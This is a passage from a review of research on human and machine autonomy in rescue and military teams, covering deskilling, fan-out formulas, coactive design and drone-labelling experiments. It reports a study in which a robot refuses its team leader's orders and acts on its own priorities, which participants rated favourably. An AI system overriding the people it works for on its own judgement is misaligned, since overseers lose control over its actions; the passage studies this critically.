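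Formosa disagrees with Prunkl even about voluntary delegation. He thinks a parent who lets a robot choose her child's school loses some autonomy, even if she opted in and the robot chose well, because she has less control over an important part of her life. Letting a robot choose groceries doesn't reveal this disagreement, since very little depends on the choice. Formosa's view seems stronger here, partly because Prunkl's own definition of agency includes taking charge of important aspects of one's life. But the two views are closer than they look, because a person can make a fully autonomous choice that leaves her with less autonomy afterwards, as many people do when they join an army.

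### How a machine can add to a person's autonomy

Formosa also argues that handing decisions to a machine can increase a person's autonomy. He imagines Sally, an elderly woman who can't move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel, but can't have both without help. A robot that finds its own way across the room can bring her the tea while she goes on reading. If she had to steer it by remote control, she would have more control over the robot but less over how she spends her afternoon. The robot's autonomy adds to hers because it takes over choices she doesn't care about, such as how to avoid a cat in its path.

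He contrasts this with Corti, software that analyses breathing and speech on emergency calls and advises the call-taker whether someone may be having a heart attack. If Corti sent the ambulances itself, the call-taker would lose a decision that mattered. So the effect on the person depends on which decisions the machine takes over, and one machine may take over both kinds.

The officer who talked to the foreman gained in the same way Sally did. Robots can also give a crew new options, such as looking into a room too hot for a person to enter.

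Sally keeps the time her robot saves, but a drone operator may not. When software takes over the steering, his commander might give him three more drones to watch, leaving him as busy as before with less to decide. Formosa's argument is therefore strongest for people who control their own time. Sally is also an invented character, so her story shows that a machine's autonomy and a person's can grow together, but not how often this happens at work.

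### Fewer options

A person loses autonomy if too few worthwhile options remain. Formosa takes an extreme example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man stuck in a pit can choose only whether to eat, sleep, or scratch his left ear now or a little later. Nobody interferes with his choices, but they aren't enough for an autonomous life.

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect many soldiers to work in teams where software gives the directions and people carry them out. They call these teams minotaurs, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body. They argue that it will often be easier to replace the person who decides than the person who carries things, because AI is already good at combining sensor data and ranking targets, while robots still struggle with mud, forests and handling ammunition.

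They think this is already happening in Amazon's warehouses. The software stores goods wherever that minimises collection time, so a worker who ignored the handheld device's instructions couldn't find them. A fire service could create the same situation by accident, for example by sending the only live floor plan to the robots' software and showing the officer just the next room to search.

Sparrow and Henschke argue that, despite the loss of autonomy, there will often be an ethical imperative to put people under a machine's command, because it could prevent friendly fire and help soldiers survive. Many soldiers might accept fewer choices in return for a better chance of getting home, which would be a good reason to give up some autonomy.

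### Options that the machine selects and frames

A person may choose freely and still be steered by the selection of options. HIIG's *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay from a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, asks how people can make informed decisions that express their intentions if an AI system has preselected the options. Suppose the drone operator's screen lets him strike now, strike in five minutes or pass the target to another crew. He can choose freely among the three, but the screen doesn't give him the option to leave the truck alone.

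Formosa points out that filtering and ordering information can have hidden effects on choices. He distinguishes prompts that encourage people to think from influences that work because people don't notice them. A message telling the fire officer that she has skipped the east wing twice is a prompt to think. Putting the east wing at the bottom of a long list could lead her to skip it without ever considering it.

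Human staff also select which options a decision-maker sees, so selection by itself can't be the problem. A commander who receives three plans from her officers has not seen the twenty they rejected, but she can ask what they left out, and she probably knows that one of them dislikes river crossings. It seems useful here to apply a version of the procedural test and ask whether she would stand by her choice if she learned how the options had reached her. If the operator would have left the truck alone had he known he could, the framing has reduced his autonomy, even though he pressed the button himself.

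### Skills that decay

Vallor worries that soldiers could lose the ability to make moral decisions about force, a loss she calls moral deskilling. She starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practice, much as they acquire skills. Soldiers learn when to hold fire by making that decision repeatedly and being corrected by people who are already good at it. If machines take over these decisions, soldiers lose the practice. Güneysu (2026) makes a similar argument in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, and expects autonomous weapons to make soldiers slack off and, over a longer period, to erode military ethics.

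Leaving a person in charge of the machine may not prevent this. Vallor argues that people need experience of making similar decisions themselves before they can competently overrule one. Today's supervisors may have gained that experience before the machines arrived, but their successors will have spent their careers watching a screen. She doubts that simulators could replace real practice, because they may lack the richness and moral weight of real situations.

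Loss of skill is a serious difficulty for the idea that delegation is harmless if people can take it back. A fire officer might freely hand searches over to robots, with good information and full authority to resume them at any time. After five years of letting robots judge which floors will hold, she still has that authority but can no longer judge a floor herself. Nobody has broken any of the conditions, but her reliance on the robots has made the delegation irreversible. If a software update disables them, she can't do the job.

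Vallor says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it, and acknowledges that computers have so far seemed to raise skills as much as lower them. Rigid rules and decision trees can also deprive soldiers of practice, even without a machine. She suggests limiting automated warfare to situations in which human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and using AI elsewhere to show soldiers morally important features of the battlefield or give them feedback on their decisions. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she adds that market and cultural forces aren't currently pushing towards such uses.

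Her argument is weaker for decisions that people rarely faced before. An officer who chooses between two trapped victims once in a career would not become an expert through repetition. The argument applies better to frequent judgements, such as whether a figure on a thermal image is carrying a rifle or a shovel.

### People who already act under orders

Soldiers and firefighters can lose autonomy to a machine even though they had given up many choices before any robot arrived. Volunteers, unlike conscripts, chose to let others make certain decisions for them. But even strict orders leave some decisions to the person who carries them out, and command by intent, in which a superior sets the goal and subordinates choose how to reach it, deliberately leaves many. A fire officer whose chief orders her to search a warehouse still decides which door to use, when to pull her crew out and whether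 to believe the foreman. If software makes those decisions, she loses the part of her work that her superiors had left to her.

On paper, a machine's recommendation constrains a person less than her chief's order, since she may decline the recommendation. But the order has other advantages for her. She can ask her chief why he wants the east wing first. If she tells him that the foreman saw people in the west wing, he may change his mind. If he insists and people die, he has to answer for the order.

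Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that a machine can't take part in such an exchange. She draws on the philosophers Stephen Darwall and Robert Brandom, who connect responsibility with the ability to address others, give and demand reasons, and stand by what one has said. Software can display the factors behind a recommendation and may revise it when the officer enters new information, but it can't accept blame or owe the officer a justification.

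Declining a recommendation can also expose a person to blame. If someone dies after the officer follows the software, she can point to its recommendation, but if someone dies after she overrules it, her decision will be on record and she will have to explain it alone. *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem*, an article from the Hertie School in Berlin, suggests that judges, who have far more formal independence than a corporal, may feel pressured to conform to AI assessments of defendants.

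There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Some people may find software easier to refuse because it has no rank and can't take offence. Commanders under fire rarely give reasons for their orders, and may not give them even when asked. If a commander orders the crew to follow the software, the constraint comes from him, and they can question him. He is accountable for the order, but he may be unable to explain why the software picked the east wing, in which case the crew has nobody who can.

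### What an observation could settle

Several of these claims can be tested. To find out whether operators are informed, researchers could show them new situations and ask what the system will do. Operators who can't predict this better than chance don't know what they have delegated. To test the claim that machines free people for choices that matter, researchers could ask officers beforehand which decisions they most want to make themselves, then count how many of those decisions they make with and without autonomous robots. This study should run for several months in a real service, which might add three more drones to an operator's workload when a laboratory wouldn't.

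To test framing, researchers could give two groups the same facts and change only the order of the options, or leave one option off the main screen for one group. If the groups chose differently, the researchers could then show everyone the full list and explain the change. If people then wanted to revise their choice, that would be evidence that the framing had reduced their autonomy as well as influenced them.

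To test for deskilling, researchers would need a longer study that measured officers' judgement before the robots arrived and again a year or more later with the robots switched off. They would compare the results with those of officers who had kept practising. If both groups did equally well, that would count against Vallor's prediction. To compare recommendations with orders, researchers could give crews the same mistaken instruction from a superior, from software, or from a superior passing on the software's advice, and record how often the crews questioned or refused it.

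Observations of this kind would not settle the dispute between Prunkl and Formosa. They could watch a fire officer freely hand an important decision to a robot, agree about everything she knew and could have done instead, and still disagree about whether she had lost any autonomy. A similar question is whether a soldier's trained deference counts as his own value. Researchers can establish how he acquired it and whether he would keep it on reflection, but a substantive theorist could accept their findings and still deny that he is autonomous.

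## Why more machine autonomy can help or hurt a team

A rescuer with four robots can't attend to the other three while she steers one by joystick. If each robot can search alone for a while between instructions, she can look after all four in turn. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, describe a trend towards having people manage more robots in the time that autonomy frees. This is the simplest argument that autonomy helps a team. It is strongest when the robots have separate jobs and weaker when they search the same building, because one robot's actions then affect the other robots and the people.

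### How many robots one person can manage

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage at once without performance falling. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is roughly how long a person then needs to get it working acceptably again.

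Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can search for 90 seconds before it needs 30 seconds of help, fan-out is 90/30 + 1, or 4. The rescuer helps each robot in turn for 30 seconds, and when she has finished with the fourth, the first needs help again.

Better navigation might double the neglect time to 180 seconds. If an intervention still took 30 seconds, she could manage seven robots. She could also manage seven if the robots stayed the same and a better interface cut each intervention to 15 seconds. So a designer can sometimes gain as much by making a robot easier to instruct as by making it more autonomous.

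With four robots, the rescuer in this example is busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. Each robot takes up a quarter of her time, so even with three she would be busy 75 per cent of the time.

### Robots that wait for help

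The formula assumes that help arrives as soon as a robot needs it. In practice a robot may have to wait because the rescuer is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays to the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If a robot waits an average of 15 seconds before each intervention, fan-out falls to 90/45 + 1, or 3, and the rescuer has one robot too many. Cummings and Mitchell treat the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many robots a particular person could handle.

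The researchers estimated the delays in an experiment with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Delays averaged 264 seconds when a participant hadn't noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in a queue. Including the delays reduced estimated capacity under the heavier workload by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The reduction was 36 per cent even with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed this within 30 seconds.

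Another version of the software pointed out busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Participants who used it became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so this is weak evidence about which is best. The researchers also counted participants as unaware whenever a drone had a problem and they were doing nothing, though they might have seen the problem and been thinking about it.

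If the finding about unnoticed problems is right, more autonomy could help less than the formula predicts. Suppose the better navigation doubles neglect time to 180 seconds, but the rescuer now checks her robots less often and takes an average of 60 seconds to start helping one. Fan-out is then 180/90 + 1, which is still 3, so she can't manage any more robots than before.

### What the formula leaves out

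The formula treats robots as independent, but Olsen and Goodrich point out that a third robot adds nothing if there are only two targets, and that robots starting from the same corner get in each other's way. In a collapsed building, a robot stuck in the only open stairwell can block three others that are working.

The fan-out formula also treats neglect time and interaction time as constant, but both vary. Neglect time falls when there are more obstacles to get around, and when operators don't trust the robot, because they step in sooner. Interaction time tends to rise with the number of robots, since the operator has to choose which one to help and then remember where it is and what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich think that regaining this context probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

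The two times can also rise together. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that reasons well by itself for long periods but accepts instructions only as statements in formal logic. If it worked alone for 180 seconds but took 75 seconds to instruct, its fan-out would be 3.4, lower than that of a simpler robot that needed 30 seconds of help after every 90 seconds alone. Driving more slowly can also raise neglect time without helping the team. At half speed, a robot takes twice as long to reach the next obstacle, so it can be left alone for longer, but it searches more slowly.

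Surprises are harder to account for. A robot moving quickly towards its goal may appear to be doing well when it is heading into a dead end. Average neglect time is also a poor guide to the rare moment when a floor gives way and all four robots need help at once.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic because their variables mix what the robot can do with how the person behaves. Trust affects neglect time, for example, so the same robot looks less autonomous when a nervous operator supervises it. Perkins also objects that these models assume a person deals with one robot at a time. Lyons and colleagues describe a US Air Force system, IMPACT, in which an operator chooses a "play" and software translates it into tasks for several vehicles. The original formula is a poor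 fit for this arrangement and for the field trials in which one person supervises a large swarm.

### When people and robots need each other

One way to measure fan-out directly is to give a person more robots than they can handle and count how many are working acceptably at any time. But this count can include robots that aren't helping, because two robots that each search the same room efficiently would both count.

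In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that designers should start from interdependence, the ways in which team members need, or can benefit from, each other's information and actions. They add a third dimension to a robot's ability and its authority to act, which is its capacity to give and receive help. A search robot could be excellent at finding its own way, and free to do so, but have no way to use a warning that the floor ahead is rotten. They compare this to playing a piece of music as a duet instead of a solo. The notes may be the same, but a duet player also has to adjust to someone else.

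Some dependence is hard, meaning the work can't go on without the other party. A robot behind a jammed door needs somebody to open it. Other dependence is soft, meaning help would be useful but isn't necessary. Designers can easily overlook soft dependence because the robot can complete its task without the help.

People seem to rely heavily on updates from their teammates. In a pilot study, Johnson and colleagues had 12 people in teams of two to eight collect coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order. Each person could see only the room they were in. Reports on what they had seen or how they were getting on typically made up about 60 per cent of their communication, though the teams could have finished without most of these reports. The study was small and included no robots, but it suggests what a team might miss if one member reported only that a task was finished.

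Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, had 24 people each do the block task with a software partner at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the person directed each movement, and at the highest, the partner could do everything after one command. The researchers programmed the partner never to make a mistake, so its errors couldn't explain any problems. It reported when it had finished a task but not where it was or what it had found.

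As autonomy increased, participants found the partner less demanding to manage but harder to follow. At the highest level, it often blocked the doorway of a room the person wanted to enter, and it and the person sometimes carried blocks of the same colour when the team needed only one. The partner spent much less time idle, but completion times did not differ significantly between levels, and the average was longer at the highest level than at the one below it.

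Johnson and colleagues also report that 83 per cent of participants were not fastest at the highest level of autonomy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the four levels did not really differ, about 75 per cent would be fastest at one of the other three by chance.

The experiment gives much stronger evidence that the partner became harder to follow than that this slowed the team down. It had no version in which a highly autonomous partner shared what it knew, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from autonomy and how much from the lack of reports. Johnson and colleagues think that designing the partner with interdependence in mind would reduce the problem, which is plausible, but they didn't test it here.

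### Three properties of a robot people can work with

Observability means other team members can find out what a robot is doing, what condition it is in and what it has learned. Predictability means they can anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means they can influence what it does while it is acting.

A robot can have one of these properties without the others. The rescuer might watch clear video of a robot driving towards a hole but have no way to stop it. Another robot might stop as soon as she told it to, but show her so little that she wouldn't know when to stop it.

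Predictability often depends on observability. In the block experiment, the partner searched the nearest room it hadn't yet searched, which is an easy rule to learn. But to predict where it would go next, the person needed to know where it was and which rooms it had been in, and the partner reported neither.

A robot doesn't have to be predictable in every respect. Lyons and colleagues describe software that learned to fly a spaceship in a cooperative video game and developed a habit of spinning the ship. There was no good reason for the spinning, but a human partner could still work with the software. With a search robot, predicting which room it will enter would matter much more to a rescuer than predicting the angle of its camera.

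### One search task, step by step

A designer can apply coactive design to a single job, such as finding out whether someone is alive behind a wall on the second floor. For each step, the designer would ask who can do it, who else could help, and what would have to pass between them.

| Step | Who depends on whom | What the design has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a flat | Soft: a neighbour has told the rescuer where a family sleeps | She can add this to the map, and the robot changes its search order |
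| Drive there | Soft: she may see a sagging floor that the robot's sensors miss | The robot shows its route in advance, and she can close part of it |
| Listen at the wall | Hard: the robot needs the crew to stop their saws | The robot announces when it will listen, and the crew can make it wait |
| Judge the sound | Hard: the robot needs her to decide whether it is worth cutting through the wall | The robot sends her the recording and stays where it is |
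| Report the result | Soft: the other robots can skip the flat if they know it has been searched | The shared map shows who searched it, when and how |

The first step requires directability, because the robot must be able to act on the neighbour's information. The second requires all three properties, because the rescuer has to see the floor, know that the robot is about to cross it and be able to send the robot another way. Predictability matters most at the third, because the crew can't keep switching off their saws without knowing whether a robot is listening.

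Johnson and colleagues add that whenever one party depends on another, somebody has to monitor whether the work has been done, either by watching for it or by waiting for a signal. At the fourth step, the robot is waiting for the rescuer's answer, and she may be waiting for a recording that never arrived. If the link has failed, both could wait until the robot's battery runs out. A designer might program the robot to wait two minutes and then return to the last place where it had a connection, and tell the rescuer beforehand that it will do this.

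You couldn't tell most of these requirements from the robot's level of autonomy. The robot could be at level 7 for driving, acting first and then informing the rescuer, whether or not it could use what she knew about the floor. But the analysis doesn't show which kinds of help are worth the rescuer's time, and every extra message lengthens the interaction time in the fan-out formula. Lyons and colleagues report that members of the best human teams in fast-changing work tell each other their broad intentions rather than everything they know. Sending the rescuer every sensor reading would make the robot observable without helping the team.

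How much this matters depends on how far the job can be divided. Four robots searching four separate warehouses fairly closely match the fan-out formula's assumptions. If the robots share a stairwell, a radio channel and a crew with saws, increasing neglect time alone could keep them busier without making the search faster.

### Swarms that do better when left alone

In the fan-out model, a robot's performance falls the longer a person neglects it, but a swarm can benefit from some neglect. Its robots usually follow simple rules, such as staying close to their neighbours and matching their direction, and the group takes time to settle into a pattern. An operator who gives a new order before the group has settled may get a worse result than one who waits. Swarm researchers call this "neglect benevolence".

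Imagine twenty drones that have scattered to avoid a radio mast and will regroup by themselves in 40 seconds. The operator sees them spread across the screen, thinks something has gone wrong, and after ten seconds orders them north. Only twelve are close enough to one another to pass the order along, so those twelve fly off and lose contact with the other eight. She spends several minutes bringing the two groups back together. If she had waited another 30 seconds, all twenty would have gone north.

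Waiting isn't always right. If the drones were drifting towards a power line, she would have to act even if this split the swarm. To know when to act, she has to tell a swarm that is regrouping from one that is failing, and the two may look the same on a map. A display showing how many drones were back in contact, and when the rest would probably join them, would help her more than one showing twenty separate positions.

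### Teammates or tools

Lyons and colleagues want to go further than making machines easy to follow and redirect. They think designers should draw on what makes human teams work, and they list five things a team of people and autonomous machines needs. The machine must have some authority to act by itself. It must also communicate, and in a way that lets people understand its intentions. People and machines should have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's strengths and weaknesses, and they have to depend on each other.

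They mainly argue that cooperating closely with a highly autonomous machine requires more than being able to operate it. A pilot who doesn't believe his autonomous wingman will support him will keep monitoring and second-guessing it, and will lose much of the benefit of having it.

Shneiderman rejects the idea of machines as teammates. One reason to agree is that a human teammate can care whether the pilot survives and promise to protect him, while a drone's software has no stake in the outcome. Lyons and colleagues cite the view that people who call automation benevolent are really judging its designers. They hope this may change as machines become more autonomous, but a more capable drone wouldn't necessarily care about anyone.

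The case for treating machines as teammates relies partly on how people see them. Lyons and colleagues cite a study that asked workers about technologies they considered intelligent, and about a third regarded the technology as a teammate. The study doesn't show that people work better because they see machines this way.

Whether designers think of a robot as a teammate or a tool can change its design. A designer who wants a teammate might have a search robot say "I'll go first, so that you stay safe". Lyons and colleagues report research in which people judged a robot more benevolent when it had a stated intention to sacrifice itself. But the statement would not make the robot better at recognising a weak floor. If a rescuer followed the robot more readily because it sounded loyal, her trust would be less well calibrated than before. A designer who wants a tool would probably leave the statement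 out and show how often the robot had misjudged similar floors.

Much of the design work can proceed without settling the dispute. The rescuer needs to know where the robot is going and how to stop it, whether she thinks of it as a colleague or a tool. Lyons and colleagues want machines to communicate their intentions, and a display of the robot's planned route does this without social language. The dispute matters most when designers consider giving a machine a personality or having it express concern for people. They should then have evidence that this improves the team's work, because it can easily raise trust without making the machine more reliable.

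### What a simulation can show

Researchers sometimes study such questions with agent-based simulation instead of human participants. They write rules for simulated people and robots, let them interact many times and record what happens. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) describes a model in which simulated people gain trust when they see tasks succeed and lose it when they see tasks fail, with each failure counting one and a half times as much as a success. The robots' openness and communication also affect this trust.

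Kalluri compared the model with a published analysis of many experiments on trust in robots. For four of eight factors, such as the robots' reliability, the strength of the factor's link with trust in the model fell within the published range. The model also ranked the eight factors in roughly the same order as the analysis. But Kalluri had used the same analysis to set some of the model's rules about trust, so the comparison wasn't a fully independent test.

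In five scenarios, each with five simulated people and five robots, trust ended highest, at 73 out of 100, with the least reliable robots, where 33 per cent of tasks succeeded. It ended lowest, at 38, with the most reliable robots, where 64 per cent succeeded. Kalluri concludes that continued work with unreliable robots can inflate trust.

That conclusion depends heavily on the starting level of trust, which Kalluri set at 70 in the scenario with unreliable robots and at 20 in the one with reliable robots. Trust rose by 3 points with the unreliable robots and by 18 with the reliable ones, which is roughly the pattern one would want. Trust in the unreliable robots ended high mainly because it started high. Kalluri's discussion gives these robots' reliability as 30 per cent, but the list of settings gives 40, which fits the reported gap of 33 points between trust and reliability.

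It is still odd that trust in the bad robots rose. If 33 tasks in 100 succeed and each failure counts one and a half times as much as a success, losses of trust should be about three times as large as gains. In the model, losses were only about half as large as gains. Something other than task results must have raised trust, and Kalluri points to the model's mechanisms for building and repairing it. Real people might also forgive a robot that keeps them informed, or they might switch it off after repeated failures.

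Kalluri's scenarios don't isolate the effect of machine autonomy either, because reliability, openness and starting trust changed along with it. Kalluri set autonomy at 90 per cent for the unreliable robots and 70 per cent for the reliable ones.

A simulation like this can still correct a mistake in reasoning that many people would make. It shows that trust need not fall over time even if each failure lowers it more than a success raises it, because successes may be frequent or other things may restore trust. The simulation is also easy to change. Anyone could rerun the two scenarios with trust starting at 50 in both, and see whether the unreliable robots still ended up with more trust. If they did, researchers would have a reason to look for the same pattern in people.

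## Experiments that vary how much the robots decide

Kalluri's simulation varied several things about the robots at once. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) gave people four simulated reconnaissance drones and varied how much the drones decided while keeping them equally reliable.

### Four drones at four levels

The drones flew themselves through a desert town and photographed soldiers. Each participant watched four camera feeds and a map, and had to make sure that each soldier on the map was correctly labeled as friendly, enemy or neutral. After five minutes, they chose a route without enemies for a supply convoy. Everyone did one mission at each level of autonomy, in varying order.

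At the manual level, the drones found the soldiers and the participant labelled them. At the advice level, the drone suggested a label in a message, but the participant had to pick one from a menu and confirm it. At the consent level, the drone had already selected a label, and the participant only had to confirm or change it. At the veto level, the drone labelled the soldier and filed the case as solved, and the participant could change the label afterwards. Rebensky and colleagues place the veto level at level 7 of the ten-level scale, because the drone acts first and then informs the person.

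In every mission the drones flew past two targets without photographing them. They also labelled two targets wrongly, except at the manual level, where they gave no labels. The researchers told participants beforehand that the drones were about 90 per cent reliable.

The results cover 41 people with an average age of 24, more than half of whom had never flown a drone:

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
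|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct targets | 84.27% | 85.00% | 89.10% | 88.54% |
| Workload score | 61.17 | 60.78 | 54.04 | 52.56 |
| Stress score | 10.12 | 10.58 | 7.43 | 8.04 |
| Wrong routes, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants got more targets right and reported less workload and stress at the consent and veto levels than at the manual and advice levels. These differences were statistically significant, but those between consent and veto and between manual and advice were not. The gains in accuracy were modest, with participants getting a little over one more target right per mission at the consent level than at the manual level.

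Consent did better than advice, which is odd because the drones gave the same information with the same accuracy at both levels. The main difference is that consent saved participants a menu choice. With about two dozen targets in five minutes, they had roughly 12 seconds for each, and one complained that labelling every target under advice was still time-consuming. So part of the gain probably came from a quicker interface, and participants kept the final decision at both levels. The message also changed, from what the drone "thinks" under advice to how it had "marked" the target under consent. Rebensky and colleagues suspect that the first wording invited more doubt.

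The route choices are much weaker evidence, because participants chose a wrong route in only 7 of 164 missions. Rebensky and colleagues take the low numbers of errors for advice and consent as a sign that the middle levels keep people involved enough to make good decisions. Yet if manual and advice were equally good, their four errors would still all occur at the same level about one time in eight.

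### What the people added

Rebensky and colleagues don't report how the drones would have scored with nobody watching, but the score can be estimated from the paper's error counts. The drones would miss two targets and mislabel two. The paper gives the number of targets in a mission as 24 in one place and 26 in another, so the drones would get either 20 of 24 right (83.3 per cent) or 22 of 26 (84.6 per cent).

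Participants at the manual level, who labelled everything themselves, scored 84.27 per cent, about what the drones would have scored alone. The drones made four errors in each mission. On balance, participants at the veto level corrected about one of these, which raised the score four or five points above the drones' own. Participants at the consent level corrected slightly more, between 1.2 and 1.4 errors per mission.

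This estimate assumes that missed targets counted against the score. The paper calls the score the percentage of "correctly detected targets", which fits this assumption better than the alternative, that the researchers counted only the labels on photographed targets. In that case, the drones alone would have scored about 91 or 92 per cent, and human supervision would have lowered the score.

Getting one more target right may well justify having an operator, particularly if that target is a friendly patrol the drones had marked as enemy. But this is much less protection than people might expect when they hear that a human checks the targets.

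### Routine work and failures

The higher levels of autonomy helped participants with the routine work of getting two dozen labels onto the map in time, but helped less with catching the drones' errors. Participants left more of the wrong labels uncorrected as autonomy rose from advice to consent to veto. They also found the fewest of the missed targets at the veto level, although they reported the lightest workload there and should have had the most time to look.

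Participants caught fewer errors at the veto level, which Rebensky and colleagues attribute to complacency. Many participants said that this level gave them more time to catch errors, so they don't seem to have noticed that they were catching fewer. But there were only 82 wrong labels at each level across the whole group, and the paper reports no significance test for the difference.

This is consistent with a 2002 experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, which Rebensky and colleagues cite. That experiment also used simulated drones, and teams did best when the drones asked for the operator's consent. Manual control did not reduce the operator's workload, and the highest level of autonomy left the operator too little involved in decisions to intervene effectively.

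The best level of autonomy can therefore depend on how often the machine fails. Suppose an operator corrects 60 per cent of wrong labels under consent and 40 per cent under veto. If the drones mislabel two targets in a mission, she corrects an average of 0.4 more labels under consent, which may not be worth the extra clicking. If dust on the lenses raises the number of mislabelled targets to ten, she corrects two more. She might also change her habits as the errors increased, but only if she noticed them.

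An agency that chose a level of autonomy from average scores in good conditions would tend to choose one that is too high for bad conditions, which is a reason to test robots at several error rates before deciding. The experiment used only one error rate, so it can't show where the best level of autonomy would change.

Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between levels of autonomy, so they can't be used to judge how closely people checked the drones. The researchers also excluded six people from the analysis because their trust ratings, or the number of photographs they took themselves, were far from the average. Excluding them makes the averages more stable, but it removes some of the people most likely to ignore the drones or rely on them blindly.

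### A robot that overrules its team leader

Every drone in that experiment accepted correction, but in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009), Schermerhorn and Scheutz tested a robot that could refuse an order. Ten students each played the leader of a team surveying rocks on another planet. The leader "measured" rocks by finding boxes around a room and solving the multiplication problems inside, while telling the robot by voice where to search for good radio reception. Only the robot could sense the signal and transmit the results. The team failed if the robot had transmitted nothing by the end of the four-minute run.

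One version of the robot did only what the leader told it to do. The other had separate goals of obeying commands, finding a good place to transmit and transmitting in time. It gave precedence to the goal with the highest priority:

Priority = importance × urgency

Obeying had a constant priority of 1200 × 0.5, or 600. Transmitting had an importance of 1600, and its urgency rose steadily from 0 to 0.46 over the 240-second run. Its priority passed 600 after a little more than 195 seconds, and the robot would then begin to transmit even if the leader wanted something else. It was set to start looking for a place to transmit after 150 seconds.

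The robot that could decide for itself transmitted successfully in an average of 2.6 runs out of 3, compared with 0.8 for the one that only followed orders. The leaders were busy multiplying and neglected part of the job, even though both versions of the robot announced the remaining time every 30 seconds. The robot that could decide for itself took over that part.

It is less clear that this freed them to do better work. They completed an average of 6.4 measurements with either robot, but got 4.5 right with the more autonomous one and 3.5 with the other. Schermerhorn and Scheutz call this difference marginally significant (p = .08). That value fits a test for a difference only in the predicted direction. A test for a difference in either direction would give about .17, which is weak support from ten people.

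The participants accepted the robot's independence surprisingly easily. Nine of the ten gave at least one order that it refused. Yet when they rated how disobedient it seemed on a scale from 1 to 9, they gave it 4.6, almost the same as the 4.7 they gave the robot that always obeyed. They also rated the independent robot as more helpful (7.3 against 3.4) and more like a team member (7.0 against 3.5).

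Schermerhorn and Scheutz conclude that people can set aside a wish for obedience when the team benefits. The robot's refusals were also easy to accept. It announced that time was running out and that it needed to find a place to transmit, and when it refused an order to stop, it apologised and gave the same reason. It refused only near the end of a run, for a goal that the leader shared, and it was right about what the mission needed. The experiment never had the robot refuse without explaining or for a bad reason, so it can't show which of these factors mattered. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned a later test of "incompetent autonomy", in which the robot's initiatives would harm the mission, and people might be much less forgiving of that robot.

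### A rule for taking control

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) presents software that takes the initiative when the robot makes poor progress, rather than according to a clock as the previous robot did. The robot has two levels of autonomy. The operator can drive it with a joypad, or click on a map and let it find its own way. In the mixed-initiative version, the operator and the software can each switch between the two levels at any time.

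The software has a map of the building and a planner that works out how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal if nothing unexpected is in the way. It compares this with the actual speed and keeps a running average of the shortfall:

New average = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × previous average

The small weight on the latest reading prevents a brief stop from triggering a switch. The software caps the shortfall at 0.1 metres per second, so if the robot stops dead, the first reading raises the average from zero to only 0.006. The average takes 20 readings to pass the threshold of 0.07. The researchers chose this threshold by comparing the software's switches with those of earlier operators.

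In a pilot test, this simple threshold made the software switch far too often, so the researchers replaced it with graded categories for the shortfall. The software now switches if the shortfall is large, unless the robot is reversing, since it may be backing out of a tight spot. Under this rule, the software takes over if the operator neglects the robot and returns control to her if a faulty sensor disrupts its driving. An alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure warning sounds at each switch.

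In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. The researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner in one area and distracted the operator with puzzles about rotated shapes in another. The same people had already driven the course in a version where only the operator could switch.

| Who could switch | Time to finish | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 418.5 seconds | 43.6 |
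| Operator and software | 374.2 seconds | 33.2 |
| Software only | 392.3 seconds | 28.9 |

Both versions with software switching were significantly faster than the operator-only version, and participants found them easier. The workload score was lowest when participants had no say in who was driving, presumably because they didn't have to think about it. The score doesn't measure preference, so a designer can't conclude from it alone that people prefer not to choose.

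The software's switching may not have produced the gain in time, for two reasons. First, when both the operator and the software could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and for four of the 16 people it made none. Chiou and colleagues suggest that participants concentrated better because they knew the software would step in. One remarked that a neglected robot would at least "do something meaningful". Second, participants had more practice by the time the software could help, because the operator-only runs had taken place seven months earlier.

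### Conflict for control

The second experiment used a real robot in a university building. Twelve people searched three areas for victims and for signs that marked hazards such as radiation. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. A box that wasn't on the map narrowed one doorway, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

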